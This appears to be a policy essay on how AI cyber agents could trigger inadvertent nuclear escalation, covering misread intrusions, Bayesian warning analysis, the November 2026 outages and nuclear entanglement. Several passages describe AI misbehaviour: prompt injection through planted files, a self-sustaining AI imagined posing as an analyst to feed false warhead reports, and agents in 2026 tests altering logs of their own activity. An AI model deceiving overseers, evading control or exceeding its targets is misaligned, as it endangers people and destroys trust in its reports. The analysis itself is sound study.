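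His argument applies well to cyber operations. A ministry with good backups can restore a lost server and consider its reply the following week, while one without backups may feel it has to act at once. The deadline therefore comes as much from the defender's weakness as from the attacker's speed. Deadlines also changed how AI models behaved when they played national leaders in a simulation by Kenneth Payne.

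*Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, examines three Cold War cases and finds little support for the idea that new technology drives escalation that states would otherwise avoid. Talmadge considers new technology "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition" for escalation. Kroenig similarly complains that studies of new weapons and nuclear stability often neglect the political setting.

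One of Talmadge's cases is MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* recounts that the alliance threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the technology for it was still crude. By the time the weapons could have carried out the threat, policymakers had become more cautious about escalation. If technology had driven the threats, they should have grown as it improved.

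Talmadge does allow that technology can cause trouble, particularly when it convinces leaders that striking first brings an advantage. An article in South Asian Voices suggests that this exception may matter more between India and Pakistan, which are neighbours with a long-running territorial dispute, than it did between the superpowers. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, describes Talmadge as concluding that technology can accelerate pressures with political and military origins.

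That conclusion fits the example of the two automated defences. Their speed determines how many replies they exchange before anyone intervenes, but their orders, which governments choose, largely determine whether each reply is stronger than the last. Talmadge's cases, however, come from a time when people made each decision to escalate, and a government could become more cautious as its weapons improved. An agent with standing orders will keep following an outdated policy until someone changes those orders, and during a fast exchange the change may come too late.

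## How could a rival misread what an agent does or says?

A rival could mistake an AI agent's spying for preparation for an attack, or blame the wrong government for the agent's actions. If the agent's owner then explained what had happened, the rival might not believe it. Human spies, hackers and pilots have caused similar misunderstandings, and agents could make them more common.

### Spying that looks like an attack

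In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) explains how a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces through their computer networks. He worries that software could spread further than its makers intended, and that a state could misjudge an intruder's purpose or who was behind the intrusion.

An intruder who can copy a file can often delete or alter it too, and analysts need time to work out what hostile software is for. In a crisis, leaders may have to decide how to respond before the analysts finish. Even if the analysts prove that the software can only copy data, the intruder could still send in something worse until the victim finds and repairs the weakness that let the software in.

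The victim may also be alarmed when it correctly recognises espionage. Data on where its mobile missiles are, for example, would help a rival destroy them. A state rarely learns whether its camouflage has worked against a spy satellite, but when it finds an intruder on its network, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed.

The government behind an intrusion may only have wanted reassurance that no attack was coming. Nuclear-armed states watch one another's forces for signs of an attack, and they have the strongest reason to look during a crisis, when discovery of the intrusion would do the most harm.

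A state may also blame its opponent for a third party's operation. Acton notes that China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. Because attribution takes time, if the United States found an intruder during a confrontation with one of them, it might feel it had to assume that its opponent was responsible. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government "assumed" Iraq was behind it, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

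Acton leaves open how dangerous such a mistake would be. Leaders might respond cautiously if they know they may have the wrong culprit, but they could also see an intrusion into their nuclear networks as the first step in an all-out attempt to disarm them.

### Breaking in for defence

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies the security dilemma to hacking. A targeted cyberattack usually requires long preparation inside the victim's network, so a state that wants the option of attacking in a war has to break in during peacetime, even if it hopes never to attack.

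States also break into foreign networks to protect their own. Buchanan describes an operation from the Snowden files in which the NSA got into five of the computers that a group of Chinese hackers worked from. It found the source code of their tools and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use this to block the group's next intrusions. But if China had found the NSA on those machines, it would have seen only a foreign intelligence service inside its cyber forces' computers.

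China would also have had reason to worry about what the NSA might do next. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires. A Lawfare review of the book describes the resulting double standard, in which states break into foreign networks whenever they can but treat intrusions into their own as threats.

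Buchanan accepts that states expect to be spied on, and the record of cyber operations since 2000 suggests they usually tolerate it. His argument therefore matters most where the victim already distrusts the intruder or the network is vital, both of which he says influence how leaders interpret an intrusion.

AI agents could ease one part of this dilemma. They speed up most break-ins, so a government has less need to break in years in advance, and its rivals would find fewer intruders in peacetime. But faster break-ins also take less effort, so a government might keep its old footholds and add many more.

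### More intrusions, and stranger ones

Analysts recognise a foreign hacking group by its habits, such as its working hours, favourite tools and usual targets. If a group that has stolen diplomatic files for ten years appears in a foreign ministry's network, it is probably there to steal files. An agent has no such history, and it can change its methods during an operation. Two governments may also use the same publicly available agent software, such as Artex, which could make their intrusions look alike.

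An agent's software also reveals less about its purpose than custom-built malware does. Stuxnet contained code written specifically to damage uranium centrifuges, so investigators who took it apart could work out what it was for. An agent can enter a network with ordinary administrative tools, and could use the same tools to copy a database or erase it, depending on instructions that its owner holds.

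Analysts also look for meaning in the choice of target, but an agent may choose a target that no official considered. Suppose an agent is looking for a rival's shipping schedules and enters the control system of a naval fuel depot because an old password works there. The rival might conclude that somebody had decided to threaten its fuel supply just before a naval exercise.

### How much is a warning worth?

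The victim may use its own agent to judge whether an intrusion is espionage or preparation for an attack. Suppose this agent flags 90 per cent of attack preparations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of espionage. Even with these rates, the probability that a flag is correct depends heavily on how common attack preparations are.

If 10 of every 1,000 intrusions in ordinary times are preparations for an attack and the other 990 are espionage, an agent might flag 9 of the preparations and wrongly flag about 50 of the cases of espionage. About 15 per cent of its flags would then be correct. In a crisis, analysts might believe that 200 of every 1,000 intrusions are preparations for an attack. If they were right, the same agent would flag 180 of the preparations and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 cases of espionage, so about 82 per cent of its flags would be correct.

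This is an application of Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. If *p* is the chance of attack preparation before the flag, known as the prior, then the chance afterwards is:

*0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))*

The agent and the evidence are the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from what the analysts believed beforehand.

The higher prior may be right, since states do prepare attacks in a crisis. But Acton's point about reassurance implies that they also spy more. If attack preparations and espionage both increase tenfold, the prior should stay at 1 per cent. An analyst who raises it to 20 per cent because relations are tense will greatly overestimate the chance that a flag means attack preparation. Unfamiliar behaviour by foreign agents could also raise the error rate. If the share of espionage wrongly flagged rose from 5 to 20 per cent,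 a flag would mean only a 53 per cent chance of attack preparation, even with the 20 per cent prior.

An official who doubts the first agent might ask a second one. The second agent's agreement would be strong evidence if it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, but agents trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the first agent wrongly flags an unusual search of a network as sabotage because its training data contained no similar searches, the second probably will too. The table assumes that a similar agent repeats 95 per cent of the first agent's correct flags and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

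| Evidence | Chance of attack preparation in ordinary times | Chance in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis yet | 1% | 20% |
| One agent flags the intrusion | 15% | 82% |
| A similar agent also flags it | 18% | 84% |
| An independent agent also flags it | 77% | 99% |

In ordinary times, an official who treats two similar agents as independent would put the chance at 77 per cent when it is really 18 per cent. A different kind of evidence, such as a satellite photograph or a source inside the rival's ministry, would help more than a second similar agent.

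A large increase in espionage by agents could lead officials to make the opposite mistake and miss a real attack. If espionage rose tenfold while attack preparations stayed the same, fewer than 2 per cent of flags in ordinary times would be correct, and officials might stop paying attention to them.

### Planted evidence and lost doubts

The calculation assumes that the analysis agent sees genuine data, but a rival or a third party can plant false evidence. Acton notes that a state whose network has been breached could leave misinformation there for the intruder. If the intruder is an agent that steals and sorts thousands of files, a person might never read the planted document. The document could also contain hidden instructions that make the agent change its task, an attack known as prompt injection.

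An article for the Modern War Institute describes a fictional scenario in which hackers plant a fake video in a state's AI-assisted intelligence system. The video appears to show a rival's commanders planning a first strike, so the state attacks pre-emptively. In 2016, a false news report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons fooled Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, who publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was also a nuclear state. The matter ended after Israel's defence ministry said the story was false.

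Summaries can make genuine evidence misleading. An analyst might write that a single source of unknown reliability saw trucks leaving a base and that they may have been carrying warheads. A model might shorten this to "warheads have left the base", and a second agent might then treat that as fact. A model might also write that "a system with 90 per cent accuracy has detected attack preparations". That would be technically true of the agent in the example, but most ministers would take it to mean a 90 per cent chance of attack, when the real chance in ordinary times is 15 per cent.

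People also leave out caveats. In October 2002, the US government published a paper on Iraq's weapons programmes that omitted many of the caveats in the classified version, as a Senate committee found in 2004. A model might do better if it is instructed to keep every caveat.

### Messages that no leader wrote

Leaders in a crisis look for clues to what their opponent really thinks, and some of those clues disappear when a machine drafts the messages. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President John Kennedy's advisers received an emotional, rambling letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 26 October 1962, and a stiffer, more demanding one the next day. They thought Khrushchev had written the first himself and a committee had written the second. Kennedy replied to the first letter's more conciliatory terms.

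If a language model had written both letters, their style would have revealed little about who was in charge in Moscow. A model might also soften a threat or harden a polite phrase without the sender noticing. If the recipient used another model to summarise the letter, neither leader would read the other's own words.

A forged message could also mislead a rival. Someone who broke into a communications network could send one in a leader's name, and AI makes it easier to imitate the leader's voice or writing style. The recipient could check by calling back on another channel if it had one it trusted and enough time to use it.

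A rival may not believe even a genuine message. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning depends on convention, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. An index is evidence the observer believes is hard to fake, such as the movement of an entire army.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the theory of nuclear deterrence, explained how a government can make its words more credible by making them harder to go back on. His best-known example, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), was the small American garrison in West Berlin. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but its soldiers would have died in one, and no president could easily have ignored their deaths. Putting them at risk made the American promise to defend the city more believable. Scholars now call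 such acts costly signals.

A government's claim that its AI agent acted without orders is weak evidence, because a guilty government would probably say the same. Suppose a rival thinks an intrusion is equally likely to have been deliberate or unauthorised. An innocent government would certainly make the claim, and a guilty one would make it perhaps 95 per cent of the time. Hearing it should therefore raise the rival's estimate that the intrusion was unauthorised only from 50 to 51 per cent.

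A government could make its explanation more credible by shutting down all its agents of the same type and revealing how they had broken in, though this would weaken its defences and lose it access to other targets. In an invented example, a rival starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the government is innocent. If an innocent government would take these steps 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent, the rival should raise its estimate to 86 per cent if the government takes them and lower it to 31 per cent if it refuses. An innocent government might refuse because it needs the agents during the crisis, and it would then look guiltier than before.

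A government's statements before a crisis also affect whether a rival believes its explanations. If it has promised that its agents never act without human control, it can't say that one acted on its own without admitting that the promise was false. A government that had deliberately automated its threats would face a different problem. In *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, a podcast about their research, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss how automating nuclear launch decisions could make a threat more credible, because leaders would find it harder to back down. But a rival that has learned to treat a machine's actions as government policy is unlikely to accept later that one of them was a mistake.

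### The stray U-2

Kennedy had to explain an unauthorised act at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to navigate by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, in the far east. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, as did American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles to protect him. Maultsby ran out of fuel but glided back to Alaska.

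Nobody in Washington had ordered the plane into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that it "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber". In his reply, Kennedy said the pilot had made a serious navigational error, expressed his regret, and promised precautions against a repeat.

The Soviet Union did not retaliate, but this is only weak evidence that Khrushchev believed the explanation. He agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in the same letter in which he complained about the flight, so he had a strong reason to let the matter rest.

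The circumstances also supported Kennedy's account, since the plane was alone, dropped nothing and went home. An agent that strayed into a rival's network might look very different, because hundreds of copies could be active at once and, on an air-gapped network, could keep running after the apology. The rival would then have to weigh the apology against an ongoing intrusion.

### An AI that acts for no state

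The third party in a catalytic crisis is usually a state or a terrorist group with something to gain. In September 2026, the nuclear-policy analyst Ankit Panda suggested in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that it could be an AI. Panda considers a system that earns enough money to pay for its own computing power and keeps running without human help. Such a system would be much harder to shut down than a model in a known data centre.

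An AI system could set off a crisis between two rivals without aiming for war or touching a nuclear network. It might break into sensitive computers while pursuing some other goal and leave the rivals to blame each other. It might also start a crisis deliberately, for example to distract two governments that were about to regulate the computers it used. Panda imagines it posing online as an independent weapons analyst whose reports always prove correct. Once an intelligence agency relied on those reports, the AI could, during a crisis, publish false evidence that a rival had moved its warheads.

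The argument has several weak points. Nobody has publicly identified an AI system that supports itself in this way, and Panda claims only that one is probably getting closer. A nuclear war could destroy the data centres and power stations the system needed, so a system that aimed to survive would have good reason to avoid starting one, though it might misjudge how far a crisis would go. The fake analyst would also have to fool governments that have satellites, spies and AI tools, and Panda concedes that this scenario assumes they do not use comparable AI to check.

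Panda's simplest scenario needs fewer assumptions. A state discovers an AI inside a sensitive system during a crisis, cannot establish who controls it, and assumes that its opponent does. A lost test agent would be enough to cause this, and the intrusions of 2026 showed that a developer may take days or months to notice that its agent is responsible. The Modern War Institute article notes that a state could use diplomatic back channels to assure its rival that a report was false. But "that AI isn't ours" is as easy to say falsely as "our agent did it without orders", and a government with thousands of agents may not be sure that the AI isn't its own.

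### Seven failures in seven days

In November 2026, a run of faults in the United States showed how easily unrelated failures can look like an attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the sequence. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA had problems the next day. The NSA temporarily lost an internal network for classified messages.

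*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that members of both parties worried seven failures in one week were secretly the work of foreign adversaries. That many failures does seem suspicious if they are independent, because if failures normally happened once a week on average, the chance of seven or more in a single week would be about one in 12,000.

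But failures can share an innocent cause. AI tools had been finding software flaws at a record rate, and organisations were rushing to install patches, which sometimes break other things. If this had raised the average to four failures a week, the chance of seven or more in a week would be about one in nine. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches to PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Microsoft and Apple traced their failures to their own updates. These accounts make a coincidence much more plausible, though they do not show that all seven failures had the same cause.

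Officials had little evidence to offer at first. On the day of the flight stoppage, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters, "We're not ruling out anything at this point" (Young, 2026, *U.S. ground stop*). He added that nothing so far indicated a hostile attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Duffy: US ground stop caused by aging equipment* (2026) reports that Mullin later explained this by saying investigators had found no "chatter", no traces of an intruder and no claim of responsibility.

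These reasons would be less persuasive in a crisis with a capable rival. States rarely claim responsibility for cyberattacks, and a skilled attacker tries to leave no traces. Acton warns that a state might rationally suspect an attack without any sign of one if it believes its opponent is good enough to go undetected. He also notes that the people who run a failed system may be tempted to blame hackers to avoid blame themselves.

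The government's explanations also kept changing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first blamed old equipment for the flight stoppage, then accused a contractor, L3Harris, of incompetence. A few days later, Mullin suggested on television that AI might have caused the outages, citing an unnamed "guy in the tech industry". Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, notes that this contradicted Duffy.

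At a congressional hearing on 18 November, officials finally gave a consistent account. Clayton testified that the failures were not an orchestrated foreign attack. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said his investigators had been involved from the first day and had found no sign of malicious activity. Mullin said he was 98 per cent confident that foreign adversaries were not responsible.

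In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a poll published on 24 November, 46 per cent still thought the failures were no coincidence. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65 per cent were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks. Also on 24 November, news broke of a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available intelligence. Officials had not linked it to the outages, but anyone who already suspected a campaign could easily have counted it as more evidence.

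None of this caused an international crisis, but American leaders needed several days to agree on an explanation, even with access to the failed systems, their engineers and their records. If the same failures had occurred during a confrontation with China, a denial from Beijing would have been much harder to check than a report from Microsoft's engineers. Mullin told the hearing that he would ask companies to warn customers before large upgrades. If a system then failed during an upgrade, investigators would know of a likely innocent cause from the start and have less reason to suspect that somebody had invented it afterwards.

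## What happens when an agent reaches systems that also serve nuclear forces?

If an AI agent disables a system that a rival uses for both conventional and nuclear operations, the rival may conclude that its nuclear forces are under attack. It could respond by moving its missiles, issuing a nuclear threat or using a nuclear weapon. The agent's owner may have wanted only to stop an intruder, and may not have known that the system had a nuclear role. No state has used a nuclear weapon for this reason, and scholars disagree about whether one would.

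### Why nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

An early-warning satellite detects a missile launch by the heat of the rocket's exhaust, whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. The same satellite can therefore warn of a nuclear attack and help defend an air base against conventional missiles. Until the mid-1980s, the United States used these satellites only to detect nuclear-armed missiles, according to a study by Acton quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. It now also uses them to guide defences against conventional ones. Russia uses its ground radars to detect a nuclear attack and also to track objects in space, which could help it attack American satellites.

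*Under the Nuclear Shadow* attributes this sharing to convenience, lower cost and flexibility. A separate set of satellites for nuclear war would be expensive and add little day to day. The United States also cut back on spare systems after the Cold War to save money, as Acton (2019) notes in *For Better or for Worse*. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) expected that once the country retired older equipment, it would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of aircraft and ground stations as backup.

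Some weapons also serve both nuclear and conventional forces. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018, *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*).

During the Cold War, an attacker generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's warning and command systems. Attackers can now use precision missiles, anti-satellite weapons or hacking instead. The United States, Russia and China also increasingly emphasize attacking such systems in their plans for conventional war. Acton calls an attack "incidental" when it is meant to weaken an enemy's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear ones.

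### Acton's three routes to escalation

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) described three ways an incidental attack could lead to escalation. He explained them more briefly later that year in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*.

When the United States attacks China or Russia, the main danger is crisis instability, which Posen's work describes. If American forces disabled Chinese air-defence radars to protect their bombers, China would also lose radars that protect its nuclear missiles, and might fear that the missiles were next. It could disperse its mobile missiles to make them harder to destroy. Washington might then see missiles leaving their bases and think China was preparing to fire them.

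The United States is more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, but it could mistake an attack on its sensors for the start of a nuclear attack. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". In his example, Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences keep shooting them down. Russia attacks the US early-warning system to help its missiles get through. The same system helps protect American cities against a small nuclear strike, so Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing to launch one.

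The third route is the "damage-limitation window". If a nuclear war began, the United States would try to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before launch and intercept the rest. It would need sensors to find mobile missiles and guide its interceptors. If China started destroying those sensors in a conventional war, American leaders might fear that by the time the war turned nuclear, it would be too late to limit the damage. That would give them a reason to act at once. In a preface added later, Acton says he does not expect damage limitation to work against China or Russia, but he worries that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not understand how poorly it would work.

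Acton thinks nuclear use is possible in all these situations but lesser responses are more likely. For example, the United States might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside the attacker's territory or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

A convincing explanation from the attacker could correct a misinterpreted warning. It would do much less about the damage-limitation window, because the sensors would still be disabled whatever the attacker intended. An owner who proved that its agent had acted without orders would therefore solve only part of the problem.

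### Code that travelled beyond its target

A cyber operation can also reach a nuclear system by accident. Acton describes how malware aimed at a conventional network could spread into a nuclear one because of a design flaw, poor intelligence or an operator's mistake. Military planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will miss and hit a nearby building, but the side effects of a cyberattack are harder to predict because they depend on connections between networks that the attacker may not know about. Testing rarely helps, because the attacker has to tailor the malware to each target, and the victim can block it once it is discovered.

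Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, spread well beyond the plant. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Those computers came to little harm because Stuxnet attacked only machinery set up like the centrifuges. It had also crossed an air gap to reach the plant's control systems, probably on a USB drive.

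In June 2017, hackers hid a self-spreading program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya spread to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. At Chernobyl, it disabled computers that monitored radiation, so staff had to take readings by hand. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, put the combined cost of NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program from 2017, at more than $14 billion. Each program was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt.

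Neither Stuxnet nor NotPetya is known to have reached a network that controls nuclear weapons. An agent could be safer than either if it examined each machine before copying itself or doing any damage. But an agent can get past obstacles that would stop a fixed program, for instance by finding a password or trying another route. Even a harmless copy could cause alarm in a nuclear network, since a victim may mistake espionage for an attack.

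### How the disabled server could cut a warning link

Suppose the server that the defence ministry's agent disables belongs to a telephone company that rents lines to the rival's armed forces. The intruder only passed through the server, but the server also manages a line that carries data from an early-warning radar to a command post.

The agent begins by mapping the network around the server. It can record thousands of connections faster than a human team and won't overlook one out of boredom. But it may miss a backup warning line if the line carries no traffic until the main one fails. A human team would miss the line too unless it had other intelligence, such as satellite photographs of a cable running to the radar station. The agent would have that intelligence only if its owner supplied it.

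Next, the agent has to judge what the server does. The server's name and software suggest ordinary telephone equipment, but one connection leads to an address the agent cannot identify. A careful person might stop and ask a colleague. A well-built agent might also stop, and could apply the same checks to the thousandth server as to the first. But an agent that reasoned with the same bias as Claude Mythos 5 in the 2026 tests might decide the unknown address was harmless.

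A list of the rival's nuclear-related systems would help, but a ministry would keep it very secret and might not want to give it to software running on the rival's own machines, where the rival could capture it. Human hackers may also lack the necessary knowledge. Acton notes that the people who plan and conduct cyber operations are generally not trained to estimate how threatening a rival would find those operations. He recommends involving analysts who study foreign leaders, but this would help an agent only if its orders made it wait for their advice.

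The agent then disables the server. It can choose a reversible method, such as pausing a program rather than erasing a disk, and can undo the action in seconds if it learns of a mistake. The greater danger comes from the number of machines it can disable. Suppose that one in every 500 machines a human team considers safe to disable supports a nuclear system. If the team disables 10 machines, the chance that at least one of them supports a nuclear system is about 2 per cent. For an agent with half the team's error rate that disables 500 machines, the chance is about 39 per cent. This example uses invented figures and assumes that mistakes are independent, but it shows that an agent could be more careful than people with each machine and still be more dangerous overall.

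Finally, the rival's command post loses its radar data. Its officers probably wouldn't assume a nuclear attack had begun, because equipment often fails and they may have other sensors. The Nautilus Institute describes how US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, assesses possible missile launches through "dual phenomenology". This means checking one kind of sensor against another, such as a satellite against a radar.

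Losing either radar or satellite data is most dangerous if the remaining sensor raises a false alarm. If an agent had cut off the Soviet radar data just before the false alarm in 1983, Petrov would have had less reason to doubt the satellites.

Losing early-warning systems could be especially serious under Russian procedures. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) reports that Moscow might start preparing to launch its missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites. It would probably not launch them until ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed in one. If an agent cut a radar's data link, Moscow could mistake a working radar for a destroyed one, at least until somebody reached the station by telephone.

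The rival might also avoid complaining about the server, because that would reveal the route its warning data takes. The agent's owner might then see the rival put its missiles on alert and not know why.

### Does the shape of the network decide the risk?

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that the danger depends heavily on how a state builds its networks. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them can keep working after losing some of its parts. Schneider considers this difference together with whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network.

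| | A few large hubs and limited routes | Many small nodes and multiple routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by nuclear and conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Hubs that serve both conventional and nuclear forces are tempting targets in a conventional war, and their loss would also hurt nuclear forces. A shared network of many small nodes is harder to disable, but its complexity makes faults and their effects harder to predict. Separating the networks doesn't remove the danger if each still has only a few hubs, because an attacker would know which hub served nuclear forces and might strike first, believing it could blind its enemy.

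By this reasoning, the effect of disabling the telephone company's server depends on the network around it. The command post might be barely affected if the radar data can take another route, but it might lose data from several radars at once if the server is a hub.

Schneider believes modern sensors are so numerous and varied that losing one matters little. She includes aircraft, ground stations and other sources of intelligence as well as satellites. The Carnegie Endowment's count of six satellites, which suggests a much more fragile system, covers only those that detect missile launches. Schneider worries more about the centres that process all the sensors' data.

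She thinks the most dangerous attack on these centres would alter information rather than destroy equipment. Operators who found one false reading might stop trusting all the others. An agent could cause this loss of trust unintentionally. In the 2026 tests, some agents altered records of their own activity. If a rival found altered logs on a machine that handled warning data, it would have to consider whether the data was also false.

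Schneider derives these claims from network theory and presents them as hypotheses. Secrecy makes them hard to test, because outsiders rarely know how a state has connected its nuclear systems. She also points to evidence that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

### Power grids and commercial clouds

Dubber and Lazar are more concerned about civilian systems. They expect states to aim military cyber agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because disrupting them would pressure a rival. Small states might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates if an attack kills their leaders or cuts them off. A robot weapon that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a cyber agent could copy itself to other computers. Dubber and Lazar imagine one that divides its AI model among many machines and replaces any part that defenders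 remove.

Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous agent in use, and that deciding what to do inside a network remained the weakest capability. The Artex campaign has since shown that agents can carry out much of an intrusion, though people still chose the targets. The self-repairing network remains speculative. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that slow or unreliable connections between machines could severely reduce its performance, but they consider this an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

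Dubber and Lazar argue that computer networks are easier for software to understand than battlefields, because standard labels describe the data that passes through them. This answers the possible objection that agents will be too easily confused to do much harm, and it is a good reason to expect them to become capable hackers. But the labels do not show whether a rival's president relies on a particular server for missile warnings, so an agent could be very good at breaking in and still be poor at judging the consequences.

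Armed forces increasingly keep their data in commercial clouds, where a company rents computers to many customers. In 2022, the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Schneider warns that moving to the cloud can concentrate a state's nuclear intelligence in a few large databases. She does not distinguish commercial clouds from government ones, but commercial clouds add another problem because the armed forces may share equipment with hospitals and banks.

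This makes a target's role harder to judge than a satellite's. Cloud software moves work between machines, so a computer that handles hospital records in the morning might process military intelligence in the afternoon. An agent could identify the computer's role correctly, but that role could change within an hour. The data centre may also be in a third country, whose government would have its own view of the attack.

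Cloud computing can also reduce the danger, because operators keep copies of important data in several places and the loss of one computer rarely matters. Software that many services depend on is a greater weakness. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority.

Commercial clouds clearly entangle civilian and military operations. They contribute to nuclear entanglement only if missile warning, nuclear targeting or control of nuclear forces depends on them, and governments disclose little about whether any of these do. Launch orders probably travel on dedicated military systems. Intelligence about a rival's missiles is more likely to pass through a shared cloud, and losing that intelligence could still alarm leaders trying to learn whether the missiles were moving.

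### Russian and Chinese views

Many Russian and Chinese specialists worry less about inadvertent escalation than Acton does. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement*, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, consider the danger real and say Russian strategists underestimate it. Those strategists tend to assume that any decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational and deliberate. Russia keeps some nuclear and conventional forces at the same bases for economic and administrative reasons, not to shield the conventional ones.

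The three Russians also judge that their country's nuclear command systems are "isolated and highly protected" and probably safe from cyberattack, though they consider the radio links to satellites more vulnerable. Acton contrasts this with the view of another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, who called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new non-nuclear threat because they might paralyse the whole command system. Stuxnet showed that even isolated networks can be infected. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these can connect nuclear and conventional networks.

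The Chinese contributors, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, find that most Chinese experts trust China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and think it greatly reduces the danger of escalation. Some suspect Americans emphasise escalation to discourage China from modernising its forces. Zhao and Li consider the risk real and growing, though less serious than many foreigners believe. But Chinese analysts worry about hackers entering their nuclear command system. They believe the United States is exploring such attacks, which would require constant probing in peacetime.

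According to Zhao and Li, China has discovered that mixing its nuclear and conventional forces may deter American attacks on the conventional ones, and it is reluctant to separate them, although this protection was not its original reason for mixing them. Some Chinese experts also favour destroying US early-warning satellites in a conventional war so that Chinese missiles can reach regional targets. They would see this as ordinary warfare, but Washington might see it as preparation for a nuclear strike.

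### Would a leader really use nuclear weapons?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, doubt that entanglement would lead to nuclear war. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a leader who fears losing nuclear weapons could instead negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or move missiles into tunnels. Using a nuclear weapon against an enemy that can retaliate would invite the destruction the leader wanted to avoid.

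Kroenig and Massa add that a leader may have no time to fire first. If a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour comes into view 100 kilometres away, the defender has six minutes to identify it, decide and launch. Automation or predelegation could make such a launch possible, but they say that no nuclear-armed state has such a plan.

Entanglement might also prevent attacks. A state that mixes its nuclear and conventional forces gives an enemy more targets to destroy in a first strike, and the enemy may avoid shared systems for fear of the consequences. But the enemy has to know that a system is shared, so this fear would not restrain an agent that had mistaken a warning link for ordinary telephone equipment.

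History gives Kroenig and Massa some support. The Soviet Union shot down American spy planes adapted from nuclear bombers without assuming that a nuclear attack had begun. India used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999, and the fighting stayed conventional. In 1991, American-led forces wrecked Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

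The Iraqi case is the closest to Acton's concern because it involved attacks on warning or command systems, while the others involved aircraft. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nobody has carried out a comparable attack on a nuclear-armed state. There has also been no large war between nuclear powers that could test either side's theory.

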